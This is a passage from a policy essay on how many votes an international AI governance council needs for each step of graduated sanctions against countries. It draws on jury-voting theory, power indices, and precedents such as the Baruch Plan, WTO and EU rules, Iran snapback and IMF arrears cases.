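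One compromise is to set the voting threshold for each measure according to how easily the council can undo its decision. Stopping a training run for two weeks does little harm to an innocent developer, while letting a forbidden run finish may be irreversible. The ratio of the harm from a mistaken sanction to the harm from mistakenly not acting could therefore be well below one for this measure, even though it belongs to step 3. The ratio would be much higher for an embargo on new chips during the same dispute.

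Voting thresholds need not rise smoothly. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, built a model that includes the harm from crime, the cost of careful courts and the cost of false convictions. In some cases, the best penalty and level of care both jumped as the harm increased. A council might reasonably require nine votes for one step and 12 for the next if only the later step endangers hospitals.

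### Better evidence changes the number

Members with poor information need a larger majority, because each vote is weaker evidence. If each member is right only 60% of the time, the thresholds for ratios of 10 and 100 become 11 and 14 votes. At a ratio of 1,000, the council should not act even if it is unanimous. Nitzan and Paroush's theorem covers this case, in which the stakes are so unequal and the advisers so unreliable that the decision-maker does better to ignore them all.

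If members are right 80% of the time, 10 votes are enough at a ratio of 1,000. The council would then sanction 94% of guilty countries and about 0.01% of innocent ones. If members are right 70% of the time, the council would need to require 12 votes to keep wrongful sanctions that rare, and it would sanction only 30% of guilty countries. Spending on inspectors therefore does far more good than raising the threshold, which prevents wrongful sanctions only by letting more guilty countries escape them.

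A technical finding before the vote has a similar effect. At a ratio of 100, the council needs 11 votes if the chance of guilt is 50% beforehand. It needs nine if a trustworthy technical body has reported a 90% chance of guilt, and eight if the reported chance is 99%. This holds only if the members' own judgements add something to the report, such as intelligence the technical body never saw. If they have all just accepted the report, their votes add no new evidence and the formula counts the same facts 16 times. The vote is then about whether the penalty would do more good than harm, and the only remaining argument for a supermajority is that it protects members against being outvoted.

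Nitzan and Paroush also assume that members recognise guilt and innocence equally well, which is probably untrue of diplomats. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the best rule for a more general setting that doesn't need this assumption. If members are so reluctant to accuse another government that each votes yes for 60% of guilty countries but only 10% of innocent ones, a yes vote multiplies the odds of guilt by six, while a no vote divides them by only 2.25. At a ratio of 100, the council then needs seven votes, fewer than half, instead of the 11 required by the original formula. A drafter who sets a high threshold for members who are already reluctant to accuse has probably allowed for the risk of a false accusation twice.

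### A sanction that seldom passes

In the table, raising the threshold from nine votes to 11 reduces wrongful sanctions from 1.5% to 0.07%, but it increases the share of guilty countries that escape from 13% to 48%. Raising it again to 12 spares about six more innocent countries in every 10,000 and lets another 22 guilty ones in every 100 escape. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm of sanctioning an innocent country compares with the harm of letting a guilty one escape, and on how governments behave once they notice how often guilty countries escape.

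If detection and enforcement were certain, a sanction's expected severity would be its severity multiplied by the probability that the council adopts it. Suppose a mild sanction has a severity of 10 and needs eight votes, while a harsher one has a severity of 25 and needs 12.

| | Cost to the target | Chance that it passes against a guilty country | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, 8 votes | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
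| Severe, 12 votes | 25 | 30% | 7.4 |

The severe sanction deters less than the mild one, although it is two and a half times as harsh. To deter as much, it would have to do the target at least 32 in harm. Step 4 would surely harm a country more than 3.2 times as much as step 1, so on these figures it would still deter more. The problem is more likely to arise between neighbouring steps. Step 4, which needs 12 votes, deters more than step 3, which needs 11, only if it does the target at least 1.7 times as much harm. For a country that rents little foreign computing power, the difference might be smaller than that.

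Most of the loss comes from offering the council only one sanction. Suppose instead that the council votes on the severe sanction first and falls back on the mild one if at least eight but fewer than 12 members are in favour. If members vote the same way both times, the target faces an expected sanction of about 14, well above the expected sanction when the council is offered only one of the two. The council should therefore vote on the harshest step first and work down, moving straight to step 3 if step 4 fails. Otherwise, members who propose the harshest penalty might fail to get any penalty imposed.

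Judges and jurors may become more cautious about harsh penalties even when the voting rule stays the same. In *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, Andreoni (1991) argued that under a reasonable-doubt test, the chance of conviction falls as the penalty rises. He concluded that maximum penalties for every offence could encourage crime, and that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. His argument supports graduated sanctions, but it also suggests a risk in raising the voting threshold at each step. If members voting on step 4 already hold back, so that each votes yes for 60% of guilty countries instead of 70%, the chance of reaching 12 votes drops from 30% to 9%.

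The agency's founders could respond to Andreoni's problem by raising either the standard of proof or the number of votes required at each step, without raising both by much. A written standard such as "95% sure" usefully requires members to explain how the evidence meets it or falls short. But it is harder to enforce than a 12-vote threshold, because nobody can check how sure a government really is.

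### When members repeat one another

The tiny chances of a wrongful sanction in the table hold only if members make their mistakes independently. Twelve governments judging the evidence separately are very unlikely to all make the same mistake, but this becomes much more likely if they have all read the same mistaken intelligence report.

Suppose the council consists of three blocs of five members, and the members of each bloc vote together on a single judgement that is right 70% of the time. Any threshold from six to ten votes then requires the support of two blocs, and any threshold from 11 to 15 requires all three.

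| Threshold | Guilty country, independent members | Guilty country, three blocs | Innocent country, independent members | Innocent country, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 votes | 95% | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| 12 votes | 30% | 34% | 0.01% | 2.7% |

At 12 votes, the blocs would sanction an innocent country nearly 300 times as often as independent members would. The fifteen members in effect cast only three votes, so raising the threshold from 12 to 15 would change nothing. Real alliances are looser, so the actual rate would fall somewhere between the columns, but the example shows that a count of votes can be very misleading when members vote in blocs.

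A shared source is worse than a bloc because it can mislead every member. If all 15 members rely on the same satellite images, and the images wrongly indicate a violation in one of every 20 innocent countries, no voting threshold, even unanimity, will push the rate of wrongful sanctions below 5%. The agency would need a second kind of evidence, such as chip records or interviews. It would also help if some members wrote down their own assessments before seeing anyone else's.

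### When members vote against their own evidence

The formula also assumes that members vote as their evidence suggests. Raising the threshold can give them a reason to vote against it, even when they are all trying to reach the right answer. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) for juries that must be unanimous to convict.

They start from the fact that a juror's vote matters only when it would change the result. If a conviction requires unanimity, that happens only when all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore reason that if her vote makes any difference, all the others must have seen signs of guilt, and they are more likely to be right than she is. So she votes to convict. If many jurors reason this way, a unanimous verdict no longer shows that they all saw evidence of guilt.

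If the council of fifteen required unanimity, members would have a very strong reason to vote for a sanction even when their own evidence suggested innocence. Suppose each member's evidence is right 70% of the time, a violation is as likely as not beforehand, and members consider a wrongful sanction and a missed violation equally bad. If the other 14 members had all voted yes based on their own evidence, a member whose evidence suggested innocence would still face odds of about 60,000 to one in favour of guilt. But the members cannot all ignore their evidence, since a unanimous vote would then be no evidence of guilt. In the stable result, which game theorists call an equilibrium, members whose evidence suggests innocence vote for the sanction 86% of the time.

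Under this voting, the council would sanction 21% of innocent countries and only 52% of guilty ones. With honest votes and a threshold of eight, the figures are 5% and 95%, so unanimity does worse on both counts. A larger council would not solve the problem. In the same model, the rate for innocent countries rises from 14% with three members to 19% with six. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the fact that this rate does not approach zero as juries grow. The result is paradoxical because people require more votes to protect the innocent, an approach that seems to follow the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better to let guilty people escape than to punish an innocent one.

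How much this should worry the agency depends on how strongly its members want to avoid wrongful sanctions. The 21% figure applies when they think a wrongful sanction is no worse than a missed violation. If they think it is a hundred times worse, unanimity produces wrongful sanctions only about 0.01% of the time, but it also lets 96% of guilty countries escape. Innocent countries are in most danger when a treaty's drafters require unanimity because they greatly fear wrongful sanctions, but the members who vote do not share that fear.

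A threshold taken from the formula avoids the trap if members accept the ratio behind it. At a ratio of 100 the council needs 11 votes, so a member's vote is decisive when ten of the others have voted yes and four have voted no. If its own evidence suggests guilt, the odds of guilt are 377 to one, above the required 100, and it should vote yes. If its evidence suggests innocence, the odds are 69 to one, and it should vote no. Voting honestly is best in both cases. If the threshold rises to 12 but the ratio stays the same, a decisive member with evidence of innocence also faces odds of 377 to one, so it has a reason to vote yes anyway. Each vote that drafters add "to be safe" beyond the number the formula gives therefore weakens the honest voting that the formula relies on.

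### An experiment with juries of three and six

People may reason less cleverly than they do in the model. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Their subjects worked in groups of three or six on a problem like a jury's, and each had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Some groups needed a majority to "convict" and others needed unanimity. The experimenters also compared groups that could deliberate before voting with groups that couldn't.

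Many subjects voted strategically. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that, under unanimity without deliberation, 31% of people with a clue of innocence will vote to convict in groups of three, and 65% in groups of six. The observed shares were a little over a third in groups of three and just under half in groups of six. Subjects seem to have understood the incentive, although those in the larger groups followed it less often than predicted.

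The group results contradicted the theory, because unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. This is partly because people in groups of six voted strategically less often than the theory predicted. A wrongful conviction under unanimity needs all six votes, so it becomes much less likely if each person is even modestly less willing to convict. If 48% of those with a clue of innocence vote to convict instead of 65%, the predicted rate of wrongful convictions falls from 19% to about 7%.

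This should reassure anyone who wants a high threshold at step 4, but the subjects were students playing for small sums, with no allies to protect and no legal staff to work out their best vote. A foreign ministry might vote more as the theory predicts. The experiment also concerns wrongful convictions, so it doesn't show how much a high threshold weakens deterrence. A unanimity rule can protect the innocent and still let most of the guilty go.

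Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding communication and mistrials to their model. Real jurors talk before they vote, and if they cannot agree, the case can be tried again instead of ending in acquittal. Both features give jurors more reason to vote honestly. Jurors who want the same outcome can tell one another what they know, and a juror with doubts can hold out without setting a guilty person free.

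The council could adopt both. Members could disclose their evidence in a closed session before voting, and a vote that fell short could keep the case open, with inspections continuing, instead of clearing the accused. But disclosure works well only among members who want the same outcome. An ally of the accused would have an incentive to withhold damaging evidence and vote no whatever it knew. If three of the 15 members always did this, a 12-vote sanction would need the votes of all 12 others. If each of those 12 were right 70% of the time, the sanction would pass against a guilty country about once in 72 attempts.

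## Vote weights, vetoes and who must assemble the majority

One way to compare voting rules is to list every way the members could split into yes and no, then calculate the share in which the proposal passes. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) used this kind of calculation to measure a body's power to act. Fifteen members can split in 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, ways. If a sanction needs 12 votes, it passes in only 576 of them.

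| Votes needed out of 15 | Power to act | One member's power to prevent | One member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 9 | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| 11 | 6% | 52% | 3% |
| 12 | 2% | 63% | 1% |

The last two columns use formulas from *The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech 2002). A member's power to prevent is the share of successful votes that it could have defeated by changing sides, and its power to initiate is the share of failed votes that it could have rescued by changing sides. As the threshold rises, each member can block sanctions more easily but has more difficulty obtaining them. In the negotiations that created the International Monetary Fund, the Americans wanted a four-fifths rule that would let them block major decisions, and John Maynard Keynes objected that it would limit their power to change things as much as it increased their power to stop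 changes.

Coleman's measure describes the voting rule before anyone knows what the members think, so these percentages are not forecasts. They treat every division of votes as equally likely, as if members tossed coins, but members who look at evidence will agree more often. In the earlier example with members who were right 70% of the time, 12 votes could be found against a guilty country in 30% of cases.

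Coleman's measure, the share of possible yes-or-no divisions among members that pass a resolution, is most useful for comparing institutions. Coleman found the UN Security Council "nearly immobilized" by its original rules, and enlarging it reduced its power further. The Council at first had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of 2,048 possible divisions passed a resolution, or 2.8%. It now has 15 members and needs nine votes, which gives 2.6%. (Both figures treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, which in practice it is not.) A 15-member council that needed 12 votes and gave nobody a veto would score 1.8%, so by this measure it would be less able to act than the Security Council.

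Adding vetoes would most hinder the mildest sanctions, which have the lowest voting thresholds. If two of the 15 members had a veto, the power to act would fall from 50% to 18% at a threshold of eight, but only from 1.8% to 1.2% at a threshold of 12.

### The American 52%

Leech points out that a body in which one member decides everything scores 50% on the power to act, the same as a council of equals that decides by bare majority, so this score cannot be used to identify who holds that power.

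MacAskill's project would be such a body for its ordinary decisions. Votes follow equity, which the plan published by Forethought divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| Non-members in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

The United States can pass anything that needs a simple majority by itself. Enforcement needs two thirds, or 66.7 points, so the United States needs another 14.7 from other countries. The eight other founders could supply them, but all nine founders together hold 67 points, only a third of a point more than required. If the eight held equal shares, one refusal among them would defeat the proposal unless another country joined. The later buyers could also supply enough votes if they all agreed, but the countries in good standing could not.

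No sanction on the United States could pass, because all the other countries together have 48 points, less than a simple majority. The United States could also protect any other country, since a third of the votes is enough to block a sanction.

Companies may buy some of the 23 points, but their shares carry no votes. If the project leaves those shares out of the count, the United States holds a larger percentage of the votes with every point a company buys. Once companies hold 22 points, the United States has 52 of the remaining 78, which is exactly two thirds and enough to sanction any country without other votes. It could reach two thirds sooner if the countries in good standing had no votes either. The plan leaves open whether they do, since its board would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment, and countries in good standing receive their equity without investing.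 If their ten points didn't count, companies would need to hold only 12 points for the United States to reach two thirds.

The opposite happens if the project leaves the company shares in the total. If companies held all 23 points, only 77 points could be cast, but a sanction would still need 66.7 of them. Any group with more than 10.3 points, including the eight other founders, could then block it. How the project counts non-voting shares would therefore determine whether America's allies had a veto or no influence.

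### Leaving the accused out

An obvious remedy is to bar the accused from voting on its own case. In a body with weighted votes, this can change the outcome, but only if the threshold changes too.

| Rule when the United States is accused | Points needed | Points available | If everyone else agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States votes | 66.7 | 100 | Fails with 48 |
| Excluded; two thirds of all shares still needed | 66.7 | 48 | Fails with 48 |
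| Excluded; two thirds of the remaining shares needed | 32 | 48 | Passes |
| The same, with companies holding all 23 later shares | 16.7 | 25 | Passes |

In the third row, the later buyers and the countries in good standing together have 33 points, enough to sanction the United States even if every other founding member objected. The founders and the countries in good standing have only 25, so they could not impose sanctions without some of the buyers. In the fourth row, the eight founders have 15 points and need a little support from countries in good standing. An American government would probably refuse to sign on the third row's terms. A vote to sanction the United States under those terms would also be hard to carry out, because half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

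In the council of fifteen, excluding the accused from the vote makes no difference, because the accused would have voted no and the sanction still needs 12 votes from the other 14 members. The threshold is also 12 if the treaty sets it at four fifths of those entitled to vote, since four fifths of 14 is 11.2, which rounds up. The thresholds for the other three steps stay the same too. Drafters of an equal-vote council can exclude the accused for fairness, but they shouldn't expect this to make sanctions easier to pass.

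Allies are the larger problem, and excluding them as well would invite abuse. A company based in one country may train a model in another, so both governments have an interest in the case. If the treaty excluded every government with an interest, a hostile majority could remove the votes of two of a country's friends by naming them as accomplices. A fixed threshold of 12 votes gives some protection, since the remaining 12 members would all have to agree. A threshold of four fifths of those voting gives much less, since ten votes would be enough. The council could also vote on each country separately, so that a government loses its vote only on its own case.

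### Two counts instead of one

A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. Usually one count weights members by size and the other gives each member one vote, so neither the large members nor the small ones can pass a proposal alone.

The summary of MacAskill's plan has such a rule for major decisions, which also need the support of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a decision, and if the smaller founders held equal shares, four of them might own only 7.5% of the equity between them. The six-founder requirement would stop the United States from sanctioning anyone on its own, however many shares companies bought. But it may not cover sanctions, because only the draft treaty lists enforcement as a major decision, and that draft omits the requirement.

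Computing power would be a poor basis for a second count in an AI agency, although it is the obvious measure of size. If proposals needed the support of countries with half the world's compute, the United States has enough to block any of them and China does not, which China would be unlikely to accept. Requiring a majority of governments in each of the two rival blocs would treat both powers alike. It would also prevent one bloc from sanctioning an innocent country because its members had made the same mistake. The drawback is that each bloc could protect its own members.

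Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his project, softened such a block with a time limit. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim rules of 1964, when the United States had 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% together, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The arrangement favoured the Americans, who promised in return to renegotiate it. The definitive agreements later capped their share at 40%.

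The council of fifteen could use the same device. Step 3 might need 11 votes at first and nine after 60 days if the accused was still refusing inspectors. The change would raise the power to act from 6% to 30%. It would also tempt a group with nine votes to wait out the 60 days instead of persuading two more governments, so the lower threshold should probably depend on something the accused has failed to do, not on delay alone.

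### The Baruch Plan

A veto lets a single member act as a blocking minority. In 1946 the United States tried to abolish the veto for one subject, the control of atomic energy.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946. He wanted an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work and license the rest. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), listed five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb illegally to running a dangerous project without a licence. The treaty would fix the penalties in advance. Under the UN Charter, however, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment, including one against itself. Baruch told the Commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

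His main argument was that diplomats would have little time to debate a response. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. People who worry about a concealed AI training run make much the same argument, but they assume even less time.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the plan contradicted the Charter, which made the great powers' unanimity the basis of the Security Council's work. But *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that he accepted that the inspection bodies should decide by majority in appropriate cases. The Soviet position in December 1946 was in effect a rising threshold, with a majority for inspections and great-power unanimity for sanctions.

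Soviet delegates also had a practical objection. They later complained that the Americans would dominate the new authority through a voting majority "on which they could always count", according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. If so, Baruch was offering to give up a veto that the United States would seldom need. The Commission's vote on 30 December gave the complaint some support, since ten members voted for the report and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the majority was less reliable than it looked. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported earlier that month that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

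The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan got no further. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. A compromise on it probably would not have saved the plan, because both governments wanted the weapon more than an agreement. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

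For an AI agency, the Baruch Plan shows that states with a veto must agree to give it up, and that they will first consider how many other members would vote with them. The United States might well be the objector this time, because it could not rely on a majority among 15 governments chosen from around the world. Gromyko's division could be a realistic compromise. The great powers would accept majority votes on findings and closer inspection but keep a veto over steps 2 to 4. Each could then block the heavier sanctions against itself, but could not stop the agency from publishing what its inspectors had found.

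### When inaction lets the sanction stand

All these rules require the accusers to assemble a majority before a sanction can take effect. Reverse voting puts the burden on the sanction's opponents, because the sanction takes effect unless a stated majority votes to stop it.

If stopping a sanction needs *r* of the council's 15 votes, then 16 − *r* members can keep it in place simply by not attending. The table assumes that every member votes, judges independently and is right 70% of the time.

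| Votes needed to stop a sanction | Members who can keep it in place | Guilty countries sanctioned | Innocent countries sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 6 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 12 | 4 | 99.99% | 70% |
| 15 | 1 | Almost all | 99.5% |

Under reverse voting, a sanction takes effect unless a supermajority votes to stop it. This catches nearly every violator, but it also punishes many innocent countries if the vote is the only safeguard. Reverse voting is therefore reasonable only if someone competent has already examined the case or if the sanction does little harm. Three institutions have used it, with very different results.

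**World Trade Organization rulings.** Before 1995, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every government agreed to adopt it, including the one that had lost. Since then, WTO members have adopted rulings automatically unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The same rule governs permission to retaliate against a government that ignores a ruling. No government has ever assembled the consensus to reject a ruling.

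This corresponds to the last row of the table. It was acceptable because independent panels had heard the evidence and an appeal court, the Appellate Body, could correct their legal errors. The weakness was that appointing judges still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. A government that lost before a panel could then keep the ruling from becoming final by appealing to a court that was unable to sit.

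An AI agency could adopt its technical body's findings in the same way, unless the council voted by a large majority to reject them. It would also have to protect appointments. If each member's term ran until a successor took office, nobody could shut down the technical body by refusing to fill its seats.

**EU fines for excessive deficits.** Governments that use the euro have promised to limit their budget deficits, and the European Commission can recommend a fine for those that don't comply. Originally the other governments had to approve each move towards a fine by a qualified majority. In November 2003 France and Germany both faced the next stage of the procedure. Each could vote on the other's case, though not on its own, and the Commission could not find enough votes against either.

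Reforms in 2011 reversed the voting rule, so a recommended fine now stands unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. That majority requires 55% of the voting governments, representing 65% of their combined population. The accused government has no vote.

The first serious test came in July 2016, when the governments agreed with the Commission that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The rules provided for a fine of up to 0.2% of national income, which would have been over €2 billion for Spain. But they also let the Commission recommend a lower amount, and it recommended zero. The governments accepted this in August. Because the Commission never proposed a fine, nobody had to assemble a majority to stop one.

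Reverse voting moved the decision, and the political pressure, from the governments to the Commission. An AI agency's technical staff would be in the same position if their recommendations took effect by default. A treaty could reduce their discretion by fixing a starting sanction for each grade of violation and requiring a separate vote to reduce or waive it. This would expose anyone who wanted to spare an ally, but it would also make the agency slower to forgive a government with a good excuse.

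Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran but kept a way to restore them, known as snapback. If any government in the agreement notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Permanent members can normally use the veto to block sanctions, but here they could use it to block continued relief. Britain, France or the United States could therefore each have restored the sanctions even if the other 14 members had disagreed.

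Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea), according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China sought a six-month delay and lost by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. If the nine governments had instead proposed them as new sanctions, Russia or China would presumably have vetoed them.

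The procedure worked as designed, but the losing side refused to accept the result. Britain maintained that the trigger required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be significant non-performance. Russia and China argued that the Europeans had broken the agreement themselves. They also pointed out that the United States had abandoned the agreement in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. In their view, the sanctions ended permanently when the resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran took the same position in a letter of 2 December 2026.

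Russia and China could not stop the sanctions, so they obstructed the people meant to monitor them. The Council's sanctions committee did not meet in the year after its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair, and Russia and China turned down eight candidates for its panel of experts, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal in an 11 to 2 vote, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The Council split in exactly the same way in March and on 27 October when it voted to hold meetings on Iran, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Those two votes succeeded because the veto does not apply to procedural questions.

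The sanctions on Iran, including an asset freeze and a ban on arms deals, formally remain in force, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*. They have not brought inspectors back to most of Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA still cannot verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The voting rule may have little to do with this, because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the fighting resumed in 2026.

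An AI agency could improve on snapback by having a technical finding trigger the process, rather than one government's belief. The accused would then find it harder to dismiss the process as a rival's trick. The agency should also appoint and pay for the monitors by the same default rule as the sanction, since Russia and China disabled the committee by blocking the decisions that still needed agreement. Lifting the sanction needs its own rule too. An expiry date would prevent one member from keeping sanctions in place indefinitely, as any permanent member of the Security Council can do with Iran, because new relief would require nine votes and no veto.

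None of these changes would make a great power enforce a sanction it considers illegal. If China rejected the result of a reverse vote to deny another country new chips, the sanction would formally remain in force, but Chinese factories would keep filling that country's orders.

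## How rising thresholds have worked in existing institutions

The International Monetary Fund is the closest existing model for the council of fifteen, because it penalises members in steps and requires more votes for harsher penalties. The Fund lends to governments that have run short of foreign currency. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, sets out three formal penalties for a member that does not repay.

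| Penalty | What the member loses | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligibility | New loans from the Fund's general resources | A majority of votes cast |
| Suspension of voting rights | Its say in the Fund's decisions | 70% of total voting power |
| Compulsory withdrawal | Its membership | A majority of member governments, holding 85% of total voting power |

The two supermajorities appear in a table of voting rules from the IMF's legal department, and the first row follows the Fund's ordinary rule. In a council with 15 equal votes, the supermajorities would require 11 and 13 votes.

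The Fund has to take the steps in order. The article on compulsory withdrawal, reproduced in an IMF history, allows it to suspend a member's votes only if the member still fails to meet its obligations a "reasonable period" after the declaration of ineligibility. Expulsion requires another such wait. These delays suit unpaid debts, which do little extra damage while the Fund waits, but they would work very poorly for a concealed training run.

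An amendment that took effect in November 1992 added the middle step. Before then, the next formal penalty after ineligibility was expulsion, which the Fund had used only once, against Czechoslovakia in 1954 for withholding economic data. In 1954, a bare majority was enough to expel a member. The Fund has expelled no one since the threshold was set at 85%.

Votes in the Fund depend mainly on the size of a country's economy. The United States has about 16.5%, which makes it the only country that can block an expulsion by itself. The governments of the European Union could do so together. At the 70% threshold, the United States would need allies with about another 13.5% to block a sanction. The rising thresholds therefore give one member a veto over the last step only. The United States might accept a similar arrangement in an AI agency, but China, with about 6% of the Fund's votes, would want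 at least as much protection as the United States.

### Zimbabwe pays and waits

The IMF starts with a mild step, a formal complaint from its managing director to the executive board about two months after a missed payment. A question-and-answer sheet on Greece's arrears, posted by the newspaper Naftemporiki, describes the steps that can follow. Within 12 months, the board may consider declaring the country ineligible to use the IMF's resources. After that, it may declare the country "noncooperative" and stop its technical assistance. Only then may it move against the country's voting rights and membership. The timetable is flexible, and the steps can take a long time, as they did in Zimbabwe's case.

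| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2001 | Zimbabwe falls behind on its payments |
| September 2001 | The Fund declares it ineligible for loans |
| June 2002 | The Fund declares it noncooperative and suspends technical assistance |
| June 2003 | The Fund suspends its votes |
| December 2003 | The Fund begins the procedure for compulsory withdrawal |
| February 2006 | Zimbabwe finishes repaying its debt to the Fund's general account |
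| February 2010 | The Fund restores its votes |

The threat of expulsion seems to have worked. Zimbabwe paid $120 million in 2005, shortly before the board was due to discuss its membership. It paid off the general account a few months later, even though Robert Mugabe's government was still in power and had no prospect of a new loan. The central bank's governor said he had printed money to buy the foreign currency, during an inflation that later destroyed the Zimbabwean dollar. Repaying the Fund this way did considerable harm to ordinary Zimbabweans.

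Zimbabwe got very little in return for clearing the account. GlobalCapital's *Zimbabwe “cheated” by Fund on voting rights* reported that the country's votes were still suspended 18 months later. An unnamed senior board member called this "a clear case of the Fund cheating a member". Critics suspected that rich countries were using the rules to serve their foreign policy. The Fund had a formal reason to wait, because Zimbabwe still owed money to a separate trust for poor countries, but it restored the votes in 2010 while that debt was still unpaid.

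The voting rule contributed to the problem because restoring a country's votes also takes 70%. A group with just over 30% could therefore keep a country suspended after most members were satisfied. If the council of fifteen needed 12 votes both to impose step 4 and to lift it, any four members could block the sanction or, once it was imposed, keep it in place. An expiry date, or a lower threshold for lifting the sanction, would remove their power to prolong it.

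### Sudan and Zaire

Sudan fell behind on its payments to the International Monetary Fund in 1984 and lost access to the Fund's loans in 1986. The Fund suspended Sudan's votes in August 1993, within a year of gaining the power to do so, and started the withdrawal procedure in April 1994. Sudan resumed regular payments and, from 1997, followed economic programmes that Fund staff monitored. The Fund restored its votes in 2000, although Sudan still owed a great deal.

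According to a summary by the IMF's legal department, the Fund's directors had agreed to consider lifting only two penalties before a country had repaid in full: the declaration of noncooperation and the suspension of votes. The ban on loans would stay until the debt was gone, and the directors endorsed ending it immediately after full repayment and announcing this publicly. This is a sensible way to reward partial progress, because lifting the first two penalties costs the Fund's lenders nothing, while the loan ban protects their money.

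Sudan cleared its arrears to the IMF in June 2021, 37 years after they began and two years after the fall of its president, Omar al-Bashir. That March, the title page of *Sudan* (2021), an IMF staff paper for the board, still listed a complaint about suspending the country's voting rights. Sudan wanted relief on its much larger debts to other creditors, which it could not get without settling with the Fund.

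Zaire responded less. The IMF declared it ineligible to borrow in 1991 and suspended its voting rights in June 1994, but the country was collapsing under Mobutu Sese Seko and soon fell into civil war. Its arrears lasted until 2002, by which time it had become the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A government that cannot pay, or no longer controls its finance ministry, does not respond to incentives in the way the deterrence formula assumes.

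The IMF adopted its stepped system after a simpler one failed. In 1985 it banned new lending programmes for any country with overdue debts. Arrears kept growing, and it gradually moved to case-by-case treatment that included rewards for cooperation. The IMF's *Payments Arrears to the Fund* describes how the staff and board struggled with the risk that generous terms for defaulters would tempt other borrowers to stop paying. An AI agency would face the same risk whenever it lifted part of a sanction in return for access to a data centre.

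### Article 7 of the EU treaty

The European Union sets its highest voting threshold at a different stage. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows governments to suspend some of a member state's rights, including its voting rights, if that state seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values, such as democracy and the rule of law. The accused state cannot vote on the decision, so the other 26 governments decide.

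| Decision | Votes needed among the other 26 |
|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | 21 (four fifths) |
| Serious and persistent breach | All those voting; abstentions do not block |
| Suspension of rights | 19, representing 65% of the 26 countries' population |

The first two decisions also need the consent of the European Parliament. Governments can skip the first, a warning, but they must make the second, a finding of a breach, before they can suspend any rights. Journalists often describe unanimity as the condition for suspending a country's vote. This is right in practice, because the suspension vote has a lower threshold but can only follow a unanimous finding of a breach.

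The arrangement has some logic, because suspending a vote is reversible and can be adjusted to the case, while a finding that a member has abandoned democracy is a lasting judgement on its government. But the rule also lets a single government friendly to that member block every sanction, including the mildest.

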